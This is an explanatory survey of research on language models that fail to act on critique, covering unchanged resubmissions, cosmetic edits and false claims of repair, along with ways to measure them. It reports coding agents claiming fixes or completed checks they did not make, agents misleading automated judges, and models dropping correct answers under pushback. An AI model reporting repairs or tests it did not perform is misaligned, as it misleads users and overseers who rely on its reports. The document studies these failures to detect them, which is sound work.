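# When language models revise without fixing: unchanged outputs, cosmetic edits and false claims of repair

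## How a revision can fail to change anything

Users often point out a fault in a language model's answer and ask for a corrected version. Many automated systems do the same, using test results, error messages or comments from a second model. Sometimes the model returns the same text, rewords it but leaves the fault in place, or reports a repair that the text does not contain.

Studies of this behaviour use different names for the same things. The *draft* is the model's first output. A *critique*, which many papers call feedback, is a written statement of what is wrong with the draft or what should change. The *revision* is the model's output after reading the critique. The revision usually comes with a message, even if it is only a sentence such as "I have corrected the function".

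In software work, an *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. Its changes appear in a *diff*, a line-by-line record of how two versions of a file differ. A developer or an agent proposes changes to a shared project by opening a *pull request*, which contains the code changes and a written description for other people to review. The reviewers' comments are the critique, the next set of changes is the revision, and the description or reply is the message.

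### An example and three failures

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) includes a short example in which the task is to write a Python function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The draft sorts the list and adds up the first three entries. It gives the right total for the task's sample list, which has no negative numbers, but for the list −5, 0, 3, 4, 6 it gives −2 instead of 13. According to the critique, the code takes the three smallest numbers of any sign and needs to ignore negatives and zero. The revision adds one line, which removes them before sorting.

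If the message "The function now ignores zero and negative numbers" accompanied the real revision in this exchange, it would be true. The failures appear if the message or the revision is different.

An **unchanged resubmission** is a revision that is identical or nearly identical to the draft. Software can detect one by comparing the two texts or counting the edits between them (the edit distance). Current models still produce them. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four models, with rates ranging from zero to 48% of revised coding attempts. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes replays in which a coding agent received a message correcting a false claim in its earlier reasoning. A single message fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of the replays with a small revision. But among 20 replays that lacked the intended fix, the agent left the defective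 code untouched in about half, and in three of them it submitted its original patch again.

Suppose instead that the model renames a variable and adds a comment about positive numbers, but leaves the sorting and adding unchanged. That is a **cosmetic edit**, a change of wording, order or formatting that leaves the criticised problem in place. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way this happens. If the critique contains the same misconception as the draft, the revision may only rephrase the error, and a wrong assumption can survive several rounds while the presentation improves. Cosmetic edits can also follow an accurate critique. In one of the cases that Yen and colleagues collected, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro played a strength coach for women and had to decline a request from a player on a men's netball team. It declined, but according to the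 critique it needed to give the user's gender as the reason. The model reworded its refusal on each new attempt but still cited the netball team, and it failed the same requirement five times.

A **false fix claim** is a statement that the flagged problem is gone when the revision does not contain the repair. The message about zero and negative numbers is a false fix claim when it accompanies either of the two faulty functions. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) calls this pattern a "Superficial Fix" in its guidelines for human annotators. The guidelines distinguish a response that ignores the feedback from one that acknowledges it in words while the content stays the same or still misses the requested result.

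The edit behind a false claim can be substantial. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a service that returned at most 100 search results by default. An agent raised that limit to 20,000 and assured the user that a fresh search would now return every finding. The assurance was wrong because the user interface still requested 100 results at a time, which bypassed the new default. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

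### Whether the problem is gone, and whether the model claims so

Unchanged resubmissions and cosmetic edits are failures in the text itself, while a false fix claim is a mismatch between the text and what the model says about it. One revision can fail in both ways, so it helps to ask separately whether the revision fixed the criticised problem and whether the model claimed it did.

| | The model claims a repair | The model does not claim a repair |
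|---|---|---|
| **Problem repaired** | Accurate report | Silent repair |
| **Problem not repaired** | False fix claim, on top of an unchanged resubmission, a cosmetic edit or a failed attempt | Unchanged resubmission, cosmetic edit or failed attempt, with silence or an open admission |

The bottom row includes failed attempts because some revisions change the right part of the text incorrectly. In the agent replays above, the runs that edited the defective code acted on the correction but implemented it incorrectly. Such a revision is neither an unchanged output nor a cosmetic edit, but it counts as a false fix claim if the agent reports success.

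For the user, the two bottom cells differ a good deal. An unrepaired fault with no claim attached is an annoyance, and the next reading or test run will probably expose it. A claim of repair gives the user a reason to stop checking. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) records a developer who asked an agent to verify a finished task item by item. The agent confirmed that 10 of 10 items were in place, and the developer's next message was a database error about a missing column. (Strictly this is a false claim of completion, since the developer had not yet flagged a fault.)

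*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, checked final reports against the record of what each agent had done. Nine reports were inconsistent with the record, and all nine claimed completion. All 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure were consistent with it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an admission of failure deserves more trust than a claim of success.

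Real cases do not always fit into the four cells. A revision may address only one of two requests, which counts as a failure to address the feedback under the guidelines from Don-Yehiya and colleagues. A message may also claim a repair tentatively, as when an agent writes that something "should" work now. Many experiments cover only one of the two questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues instructed the revising model not to mention in its final response that the text was a revision. This makes repairs easy to compare but leaves almost no room for claims about them.

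### When no change is the right response

The table covers only cases where the critique is correct. If the critique is wrong, or the draft already meets it, the model should leave the text alone and explain why. If the draft in the example had already filtered out negative numbers, the model would have been right to return it unchanged.

Models that change their answers too readily lose correct ones. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) returned a chemistry model's answers to it with the message that they were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. It treated the message as an instruction to change something rather than as evidence about the answer.

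*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes *unsupported yielding*, giving up a correct answer when the user pushes back without new information, from *rational updating*, correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. As the title indicates, training that suppresses yielding can also weaken updating, so a model that keeps its answers under pressure may have become less able to learn from a good critique.

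Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, built the distinction into a training reward for scientific questions. They compare the answer before and after the critique, which gives four outcomes, and attach a score to each:

- wrong, then right (correction): +1.0
- right, then wrong (sycophancy): −1.0
- right both times (robustness): +0.6
- wrong both times (boundary): −0.1

An unchanged answer earns 0.6 if it was right to begin with and loses 0.1 if it was wrong. Xu and colleagues kept the penalty small because they regard a persistent error mostly as a limit of the model's knowledge, and they feared that a heavier penalty would teach the model to revise blindly.

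A count of unchanged texts means little unless the drafts are known to be faulty. Researchers can ensure this by criticising only answers that have failed a test, or by inserting the fault themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took good responses and had a model insert a specific error, such as a swapped cause and effect, then checked by hand whether the result was really wrong. It was wrong in 92.2% of 64 samples from mathematics, coding and similar hard questions, but in only 59.4% of 32 creative writing samples. In the other two fifths of the creative pieces, a model could reasonably have left the text unchanged. The main results exclude creative writing.

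### Why failed revisions matter for training

Developers also use revisions to train models, and there a failed revision does harm beyond the conversation that produced it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, set out a method in three steps, with summaries of Reddit posts as the main task. A model writes several revisions of a draft in response to a human critique. A model then picks the revision that seems to incorporate the critique best. Finally, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) adjusts a model so as to maximise

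log p(revision | task),

the log-probability of the chosen revision given the original task.

Neither the draft nor the critique appears in that expression. The training step therefore does not separate the words in the revision that answer the critique from those the model carried over from the draft, and it makes all of them more likely. The model learns the draft's fault if the chosen revision is a copy, and learns the same fault in different words if the revision is a cosmetic edit.

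Crowd workers found the critique's most important point in only 57.4% of the chosen summaries, compared with 49.6% when a revision was chosen at random and 30.8% when the model revised without seeing a critique. Some revisions were exact copies of the draft. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reported frequent copying when the model had no critique. Asked to improve a summary about a Mother's Day invitation, the model capitalised the first letter and added a comma.

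Evaluators still preferred the chosen revisions to the drafts 69.1% of the time. In the 2023 paper, Scheurer and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the drafts themselves, which shows what training would achieve if no revision had changed anything. With 5,000 training examples, evaluators preferred that model's summaries to human-written ones 27.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the model trained on revisions, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. With 100 examples, the two models tied. Revising helped only modestly, and one plausible reason is that so many revisions missed the main point.

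Code allows a stricter filter, and Chen and colleagues kept only revisions that passed the task's unit tests, which are short programs that check a function's output. This excludes unchanged resubmissions, since the drafts had already failed those tests. Their model, fine-tuned for revision, produced 30 revisions for each of 128 tasks. A single revision passed 19% of the time, and 61% of the tasks had at least one that passed, which left 78 training examples.

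Later methods keep some version of this check. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful, because a correct answer alone does not show that the critique contributed to it. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes incorrect revisions in the training set but penalises them. On problems that its model had persistently failed, 36.47% of revisions were valid after a step-by-step critique, and about 2% after a bare statement that the solution was incorrect. Some of the failures were due to the critiques, only 60% of which were valid.

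### The word-removal test of 2022 and 2023

Before training on revisions, Scheurer and colleagues had to find out which models could act on a critique at all. They devised a test for this in 2022 and repeated it in the 2023 paper. A program generated sentences containing the words "nice person" and one to ten offensive words from a fixed list of 25. The model had to remove one, two or three named words and leave the rest unchanged. In the printed example, it had to remove "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot". A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

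The models were GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and versions of it trained further to follow instructions, called InstructGPT and FeedME. The table shows the percentage of exact matches by approximate model size, in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Model and year of test | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2022 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 38.5 |
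| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 35.6 |
| GPT-3, 2023 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8.2 | 38.5 |
| FeedME, 2023 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 35.8 |

Only the 175-billion-parameter models succeeded more than a negligible share of the time, and even they missed the target in more than 60% of cases. Training to follow instructions did not improve results at that size. The scores do not show how the models failed, because exact-match scoring treats a sentence returned untouched the same as one that lost the right word but kept a stray comma. The second kind of failure could easily occur in the printed example, where the target, "such a nice person and an idiot", also omits the comma that stood before "and an idiot", although the instruction was to change nothing else.

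These figures describe models several generations old. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 newer models related tasks, with requirements such as an exact word count or a list of forbidden words. A program reported every remaining violation after each of up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models had more attempts and different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly with those from 2022, but larger models no longer do better as consistently. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, reached 56.0%.

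## Measuring whether a revision changed the text or the substance

Researchers check revisions in several ways, from a simple comparison of two texts to a review of every claim in the accompanying message. One sentence is enough to show what each check can detect. Suppose a model's draft is "The drug reduced deaths by 40% in the trial." According to the critique, the correct figure is 14%. The model might return any of these:

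- Revision A: "The drug reduced deaths by 40% in the trial."
- Revision B: "In the trial, the drug cut deaths by 40%."
- Revision C: "The drug reduced deaths by 14% in the trial."

Revision A resubmits the text unchanged, revision B makes only a cosmetic edit, and revision C repairs the error. The model might also say "I have corrected the figure", which is true only of C.

| Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
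| Identical to the draft? | Yes | No | No |
| Edit distance ratio | 0 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Figure in the sentence | 40% | 40% | 14% |
| Criticised problem repaired? | No | No | Yes |
| "I have corrected the figure" | False | False | True |

### Exact match

The simplest check compares the revision with the draft character by character, which detects only unchanged outputs. An exact match is conclusive evidence that the text did not change, but a single added space prevents a match, so the number of exact matches is a minimum for the number of revisions that left the substance unchanged.

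When a model revises several times, the choice of which earlier drafts to compare with also matters. In one coding task described by Yen and colleagues, the tests called a function whose name appeared only in the feedback. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its first attempt as attempts 2 and 3. In attempt 4 it identified the naming mismatch as a copy-paste error in the task but kept the old name. Attempt 5 was identical to attempt 1, but comparing it only with attempt 4 would miss this. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare each unsuccessful output with all earlier drafts. They distinguish a *terminal fixed point*, where the last three drafts are identical, from a *terminal cycle*, where the model ends by going through the same series of two to four drafts twice.

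Code needs a further step. Suppose the trial figure comes from a program with the line `reduction = 40`, and the revision reads `reduction = 40  # corrected figure`. The added comment doesn't change what the program does. Software can ignore such differences by parsing both versions into syntax trees, which represent the code's structure without comments, blank lines or optional spacing. If the trees match, nothing of substance has changed. Deleting all the spaces instead would be a mistake in Python, where indentation affects what the code does. A renamed variable still counts as a change unless the software also replaces names with standard placeholders. For prose, the nearest equivalent is to ignore case and punctuation, which would not catch B.

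### Edit distance ratio

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, divide it by the combined length of both texts:

edit distance ratio = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / (length of draft + length of revision)

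The units can be characters or words. If we count words and ignore case and punctuation, the draft and all three revisions have nine words each, so the denominator is 18. The distance for A is 0. Turning the draft into B takes seven edits: three insertions ("in the trial" at the start), one substitution ("cut" for "reduced") and three deletions ("in the trial" at the end). The distance for B is therefore 7/18, or 0.39. C takes one substitution, so its distance is 1/18, or 0.06.

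The cosmetic edit scores seven times as high as the repair, and its score is not far from 0.5, the maximum for two texts of equal length. In a 500-word article, the same one-word repair would score 0.001, and researchers who treated very low ratios as "nearly identical" would count it as a failure. Kumar and colleagues used the ratio to show that some trained models often left their drafts untouched. It can detect copying, but it cannot show that a revision fixed anything.

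A narrower measure compares the change the critique requested with the change the model made. Jiang and colleagues did this for length. They kept each draft fixed, varied the target word count, and recorded how many words the model added or removed. They call a revision "zero action" if the word count stays the same, even if the wording changes. For one model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request they tested between removing 10 words and adding 20. Unlike plain edit distance, this measure doesn't count rewording at the same length as activity, but it only works for critiques about length. B and C both have nine words, so both would count as zero action, although C is a complete repair.

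### The final answer and the criticised requirement

If a task has a short answer, software can extract it from the draft and the revision and compare the two. Kumar and colleagues used this method to track how often a model's second answer differed from its first. For the trial sentence, the answer is the figure, which is 40 in A and B and 14 in C. This is the first check to separate the cosmetic edit from the repair. It would also count a revision with the figure 25% as changed, so a second check has to establish whether the new answer is right. The comparison also misses repairs that leave the answer unchanged, such as correcting a faulty step in a calculation that happened to give the correct result.

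The most direct check is whether the revision meets the requirement raised in the critique. A program could accept a revision if it contains "14%" and does not contain "40%". This gives the right result for A, B and C, but it would wrongly reject "The drug reduced deaths by 14%, not 40%" and wrongly accept "The drug increased deaths by 14%".

In practice, rule-based checks both pass failed runs and fail successful ones. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the rule-based checks of five web-browsing benchmarks with the verdicts of experts who had reviewed the agents' runs. When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, so a study that relied on them would count many successful runs as failures.

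Tests for code can be faulty too. Yen and colleagues found that in 15 of their 100 coding tasks, the tests called a function that the task never named. A model could pass only by guessing the name or learning it from the feedback. The researchers left these tasks out of most of their coding comparisons. Feedback can also reveal too much. In this study, it showed up to two failed tests with the expected output, and a model could pass those tests by writing special cases for them. The instructions told models not to do this, but only tests that the model has not seen can show whether the general fault is gone.

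Jiang and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by using the same programmed rules to generate critiques and determine success, so a revision that does everything the critique asks will pass. For two of their three task types, each case also includes a human-written text that meets all the requirements, which shows that the request was possible.

### Comparing the message with the diff

None of these checks uses the message. To find false fix claims, a reviewer or a program has to compare the message with the diff:

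1. Divide the message into separate claims.
2. For each claim, work out what the diff would contain if the claim were true.
3. Look for that change, and mark the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to decide from the diff.
4. For claims about how the work behaves or how the model tested it, consult a test run or the record of commands.

If B's message, "I have corrected the figure", were true, the diff would replace 40% with another number. Instead, the diff moves "in the trial" and replaces "reduced" with "cut", while 40% appears in both versions, so the claim is false. Exact match and edit distance would miss this because B differs a lot from the draft. Extracting the figure or testing the requirement shows that the problem remains, and comparing the message with the diff shows that the model reported a correction it didn't make.

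If the same message came with A, the diff would be empty. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) recommends that reviewers look for an empty diff first, since this takes no knowledge of the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports consistently high automatic similarity scores between message and diff for agents' pull requests. These scores can't replace checking the message against the diff, because a false message can be about exactly the right subject.

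The fourth step matters most for claims of testing. In one case from *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required reports for both development cases. Only the record of commands could show that the agent had never run the final version. *AgentSWE* also judges each claim only by what the agent asserted. If an agent says that its program passed during development, a later failure on unseen cases does not make that claim false.

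*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) used a quicker screen on coding agents, flagging messages that claimed completion when hidden tests failed. Review confirmed 13 of the 15 provisional flags. Two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, had run the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps that could be checked. An agent can therefore truthfully report that it ran the tests and still be wrong that it finished the task.

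The details of such a check can decide its result. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, examined ten announced code fixes on a platform that they run themselves. They looked at three things:

- whether the file's modification time was at or after the announcement
- whether the claimed code was in the named file
- whether it was anywhere in the code they searched

Seven fixes passed the first check, six the second and eight the third. Lei and Lei conclude that 40% of the claims failed verification, but the failures look less serious in their own breakdown, because the code was found in all four cases. Two announcements named the wrong file, one file was in a directory outside the search, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their verdict on the fourth. The time check is also questionable, because an agent that repairs a file before announcing the repair leaves a modification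 time earlier than the announcement. A diff against the critiqued version avoids both problems, because it covers every changed file and shows whether the code is new.

### Transition rates

To summarise many revisions, most studies compare the share of correct answers before and after. This net change combines two opposite movements:

- The **wrong-to-right rate** is the share of all problems that the model answered wrongly at first and rightly after revision.
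- The **right-to-wrong rate** is the share of all problems that the model answered rightly at first and wrongly after revision.

The net change in accuracy is the share of problems where the answer went from wrong to right, minus the share where it went from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check its answers to mathematics problems, without telling it which were wrong. The model corrected its answers to 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%, so accuracy fell by 11.2 points, from 52.6% to 41.4%.

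A net change near zero can mean that the model changed almost nothing or that its gains and losses cancelled out. Kumar and colleagues also tried Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own work. The net change was −1.0 points in mathematics and −1.2 in coding, where they used the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. In mathematics, revision turned wrong answers into right ones on 3.2% of the problems and right answers into wrong ones on 4.2%. In coding, the figures were 9.8% and 11.0%, so the share of answers that switched between right and wrong was almost three times as large.

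Some studies divide by different totals, so their figures can't be compared without conversion. Kumar and colleagues' model, trained with their own method, corrected 5.8% of all problems, which is 14.5% of the 40% it had answered wrongly. Yen and colleagues count individual requirements instead of whole problems. Their repair rate is the share of initially failed requirements that the best later attempt meets, and their regression rate is the share of initially met requirements that it breaks.

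The two transition rates also do not show what happened on problems that stay wrong. A, B and a revision with the figure 25% would all count as wrong both times, although the model ignored the critique in the first two and tried to act on it in the third. A study of unchanged outputs needs to split these problems by whether the answer changed.

### Retrying without a critique

A wrong-to-right rate can include corrections that the critique did not cause. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. This is especially likely when researchers select only failed drafts, since some of those failures were bad luck. Asking for a revision may also help by itself, because it prompts the model to reread its work. If the model that wrote the trial sentence still has the trial report in its input, it may find the 14% without any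 critique.

A study therefore needs a control, in which the same model tries the same problems again without feedback. Yen and colleagues gave the model only the original task, with neither the draft nor a critique, which measures how much another attempt helps. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed the model the draft and asked it to improve it without saying what was wrong, which measures how much rereading helps. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of their planted errors without a critique and 95.6% with one, so the critique accounts for about nine percentage points. A third version tells the model only that its answer failed, which separates the effect of the critique's content from the effect of knowing there was an error.

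Counts of unchanged text need a control because two independent attempts at a very short function may be identical by chance. Copying is the likely explanation for unchanged text only if revisions match the draft more often than independent attempts match each other.

### Judges and what they should see

When no program can test the requirement, researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether the revision fixed the problem. This judge should see the task, the draft, the critique and the revision, but not the revising model's account of what it changed. A claim such as "I have corrected the figure" could sway the judge before it checks the figure. Researchers also couldn't use the verdict to test whether the claim is true, because the verdict would partly depend on the claim. For the same reason, they should remove comments such as `# corrected figure` from code before the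 judge sees it.

Lù and colleagues found that agents' statements can mislead judges. In one example, a judge accepted an agent's false claim that it had succeeded. None of the 12 judges they tested, based on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to experts.

Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label each revision from a line-by-line diff, without the name of the model that wrote it or any verdict on that model's attempts. Each label had to be supported by an exact quotation from the revision. Claude Sonnet independently labelled a sample of 165 revisions, and the two annotators agreed on 80% of them about whether the revision addressed all, some or none of the feedback. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 overall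 and 0.53 for tasks that require specialist knowledge. Both annotators are models from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes, and there were no human labels to rule that out.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked their judge against humans. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors, where the judge had the exact solution, but 0.24 for real conversations, only slightly better than chance. Users often do not say what a correct answer would look like, and the researchers treat their results on real conversations as an approximation.

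They also tested judges that compare two responses without seeing the critique. When the responses differed only by a planted error, the judge chose the correct one at least 96.6% of the time. They then paired two revisions of the same faulty response by Gemini 3 Flash, one made without feedback that left the error in and one made with feedback that fixed it. The judge preferred the repaired version 54.6% of the time, and otherwise chose the faulty one or called a tie. These cases were harder, but the revisions made without feedback also contained more style changes, which the judge tended to reward. In real conversations the judge chose the repaired version in only 34% of such pairs, although that figure depends on the judge with a kappa of 0.24 to identify which version was repaired.

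A judge that flags most unrepaired revisions may simply flag most revisions. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, offers a way to test for this. He took correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. He then calculated

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

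A judge based on a 14-billion-parameter model received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four categories, but these faults did not alter the reply, so it flagged the correct originals just as often and its paired discrimination was zero. A smaller judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all of the correct ones. To test a judge of revisions in the same way, researchers could give it C and a copy of C with the 40% put back.

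The same 14-billion-parameter model did much better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all the faults in those four categories and none of the 100 correct runs. But it did not reliably check the reply against the steps. It always flagged one of four invented promises to the customer, but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. Because a judge may have all the evidence it needs and still not compare it with the message, it helps to list the claims and ask about each one. The wording of the question also matters. In *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026), a judge received a diff and a claim about the code in the form of a test. Changing only the question the judge had to answer about them moved precision by 40 to 67 points.

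In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well six open models detect commit messages that do not match the diff. They altered accurate messages in seven ways, including adding a change that the code did not contain. On average, the models caught 86% of the false messages but also flagged 36% of the accurate ones. The models did best when a message named the wrong file or component and worst when it misstated the purpose of a change.

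That many false alarms would be a serious problem in real projects, where false messages are rare. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found a severe mismatch in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, or 17 in every 1,000. At the average rates above, a detector would correctly flag about 15 of those 17 and wrongly flag about 350 of the remaining pull requests. About one flag in 25 would be right.

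Newer judges appear to do better, at least in controlled settings. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of deceptive behaviour by agents, used Claude Fable 5 as a judge and gave it the facts of each task. The judge agreed with the combined verdict of five human annotators on 97 of 100 sampled cases. Most of the disagreements were about information the agent had left out rather than false statements it had made.

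## Reasoning questions with feedback based on the right answer

A model may fail to repair its draft because the critique was poor. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* by showing the critique writer the right answer. The models they tested came out between December 2024 and April 2025, so the results apply to systems several generations older than those of late 2026.

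### Ten attempts at each question

A *solver* model answers a question and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, a second model writes a critique. It is given the question, all the attempts so far, the right answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution. It has to explain which step went wrong or how to reach the right answer, without revealing that answer. The solver then gets the question again, with all its earlier answers and their critiques. The loop ends when the solver is right or has made ten attempts.

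The researchers compared three kinds of critique:

- **Binary:** "Your answer was incorrect. Please answer the question again."
- **Self-generated:** the solver model writes the critique itself, and sees the right answer only while doing so.
- **Strong-model:** GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the critique. The researchers chose it because its critiques were about as good as those from more expensive models.

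A program replaced the final answer with "[masked]" wherever a critique revealed it. It masked the correct letter for multiple-choice questions and every accepted form of the answer for trivia.

| Task | Type of question | Available to the critique writer | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | Full solution | 30 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | Full solution | 500 |
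| GPQA | Advanced science, four options | Full solution | 198 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects, four options | Answer only | 10% sample |
| MMLU Pro | Harder exams, up to ten options | Answer only | 10% sample |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | Answer only | 10% sample |
| PopQA | Facts about people and things | Answer only | 10% sample |
| Five-digit multiplication | Arithmetic | Generated solution | 450 |
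| Five-digit multiplication in base 16 | Arithmetic | Generated solution | Not stated |

The five solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which reasons at length before it answers.

Only wrong answers go back to the solver, so the right-to-wrong rate is zero by design and accuracy cannot fall. The study therefore cannot show whether a solver would also abandon right answers when criticized. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, the chemistry model was told it was wrong whether or not it was, and this lowered its accuracy by 3.2–3.7 points after the first training stage and by 8.7–9.2 points after the third.

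### Where accuracy levels off

Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then slowed. On AIME 2024, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking started at around 50% and the other solvers at 20–35%. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15–25 points below the researchers' *target accuracy* on AIME 2024, or about five to seven of its 30 problems. On GPQA the gap was 3–8 points, or about 6 to 16 of its 198 questions.

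The target is the accuracy of an ideal solver that makes full use of every critique it receives. It can be below 100% because some critiques are wrong. For the calculation, the paper refers to its classification of the remaining errors but prints no formula. The most natural reading is:

target accuracy = final accuracy + share of problems left unsolved because of feedback resistance

If that is right, the gap is the share of problems that the classification attributed to resistance, so it is only as reliable as those labels and does not independently confirm them.

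The solvers used much of the feedback. With critiques from a strong model, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than with binary critiques. Llama 4 Scout gained even more, 33.3 and 13.1 points.

The main comparison has no control in which the solver retries without feedback, but another part of the paper allows a rough check. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times and grouped the questions by how often it was right. On 58 GPQA questions, it was right at most 10% of the time. Its accuracy on these rose from 3.4% on the first answer to 81.0% after feedback, whereas ten independent attempts with a 3.4% chance each would solve about 29%. On 122 similarly hard TriviaQA questions, accuracy rose from 4.1% to 75.4%, compared with about 34% for ten independent attempts. So feedback had already fixed most of the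 errors by the time accuracy plateaued.

### How the researchers sorted the remaining errors

The researchers read failed cases and defined three categories. *Feedback resistance* means that the solver did not properly use clear and accurate feedback. *Feedback quality* covers critiques that were wrong, ambiguous or irrelevant. *Other* includes ambiguous questions and answers in the wrong format. OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the problems that the two Claude solvers had not solved after ten rounds.

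The paper gives percentages without counts, so the last column shows the smallest number of unsolved problems that would produce those percentages. Multiples of these numbers would also fit.

| Task | Solver | Resistance | Feedback quality | Other | Smallest count that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% | 175 |
| MMLU Pro | With thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% | 78 |
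| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Unknown |
| GPQA | With thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% | 7 |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% | 76 |
| TriviaQA | With thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% | 46 |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Unknown |
| AIME 2024 | With thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% | Unknown |

(For Claude 3.7 on MMLU Pro, 82 problems would also match, apart from one figure that would be off by a tenth of a point.)

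The highest percentages come from the smallest groups. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so "100%" there may mean half a dozen of them. On MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, which have larger groups, resistance accounts for 63–72% and bad critiques for a quarter or more. In one bad critique, about a homeowner who had missed two insurance premiums before a fire, GPT-4.1 mini wrote that the insurer's duty to pay depended on the premiums. The duty was actually independent of them, so following the critique would have led the solver away from the right answer.

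To check the classification, two people independently labelled 50 randomly chosen errors from each task. Their labels agreed with o4-mini's 96% of the time and with GPT-4.1 mini's 78% of the time. The source of the 50 AIME 2024 errors is unclear, since the two Claude solvers had fewer than 50 wrong answers between them even before any feedback.

The paper also does not explain how the six categories in o4-mini's instructions, which include "too complicated" and "impossible to solve", became the three published ones. The instructions include only the first five rounds, so o4-mini could not distinguish a solver that began to act on the critique in round six from one that never did.

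The answer key is also not always right. The paper illustrates feedback resistance with an MMLU question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). Llama 4 Scout chose wheat, citing the plant breeder Norman Borlaug's work. The critique hinted at another cereal without giving a reason, and the model chose wheat again. There is a good case for wheat, since Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico began in the 1940s, about two decades before the high-yielding rice varieties of the 1960s.

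### Repeated answers, new errors and inability

In this study, resistance includes both solvers that return the same wrong answer ten times and solvers that try ten different wrong answers, so it is broader than unchanged resubmission. The paper does not report how often answers were identical. Yen and colleagues later counted identical resubmissions separately for code.

The multiple-choice results give some information about repetition. A GPQA question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt, even if all it took from the critique was that its answer was wrong. If a question is still unsolved after ten valid attempts, at least seven of those attempts repeated a rejected option. With binary feedback, Llama 4 Maverick ended at 85.9% on GPQA, which leaves about 28 such questions.

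Jiang, Zhang and colleagues observed the same behaviour directly. They had worried that solvers would reach the right answer by elimination, but found that the solvers often stayed with one or two options throughout. They don't report how often this happened. A solver that repeated an answer letter may also have written a new argument for it, so the text was not necessarily unchanged.

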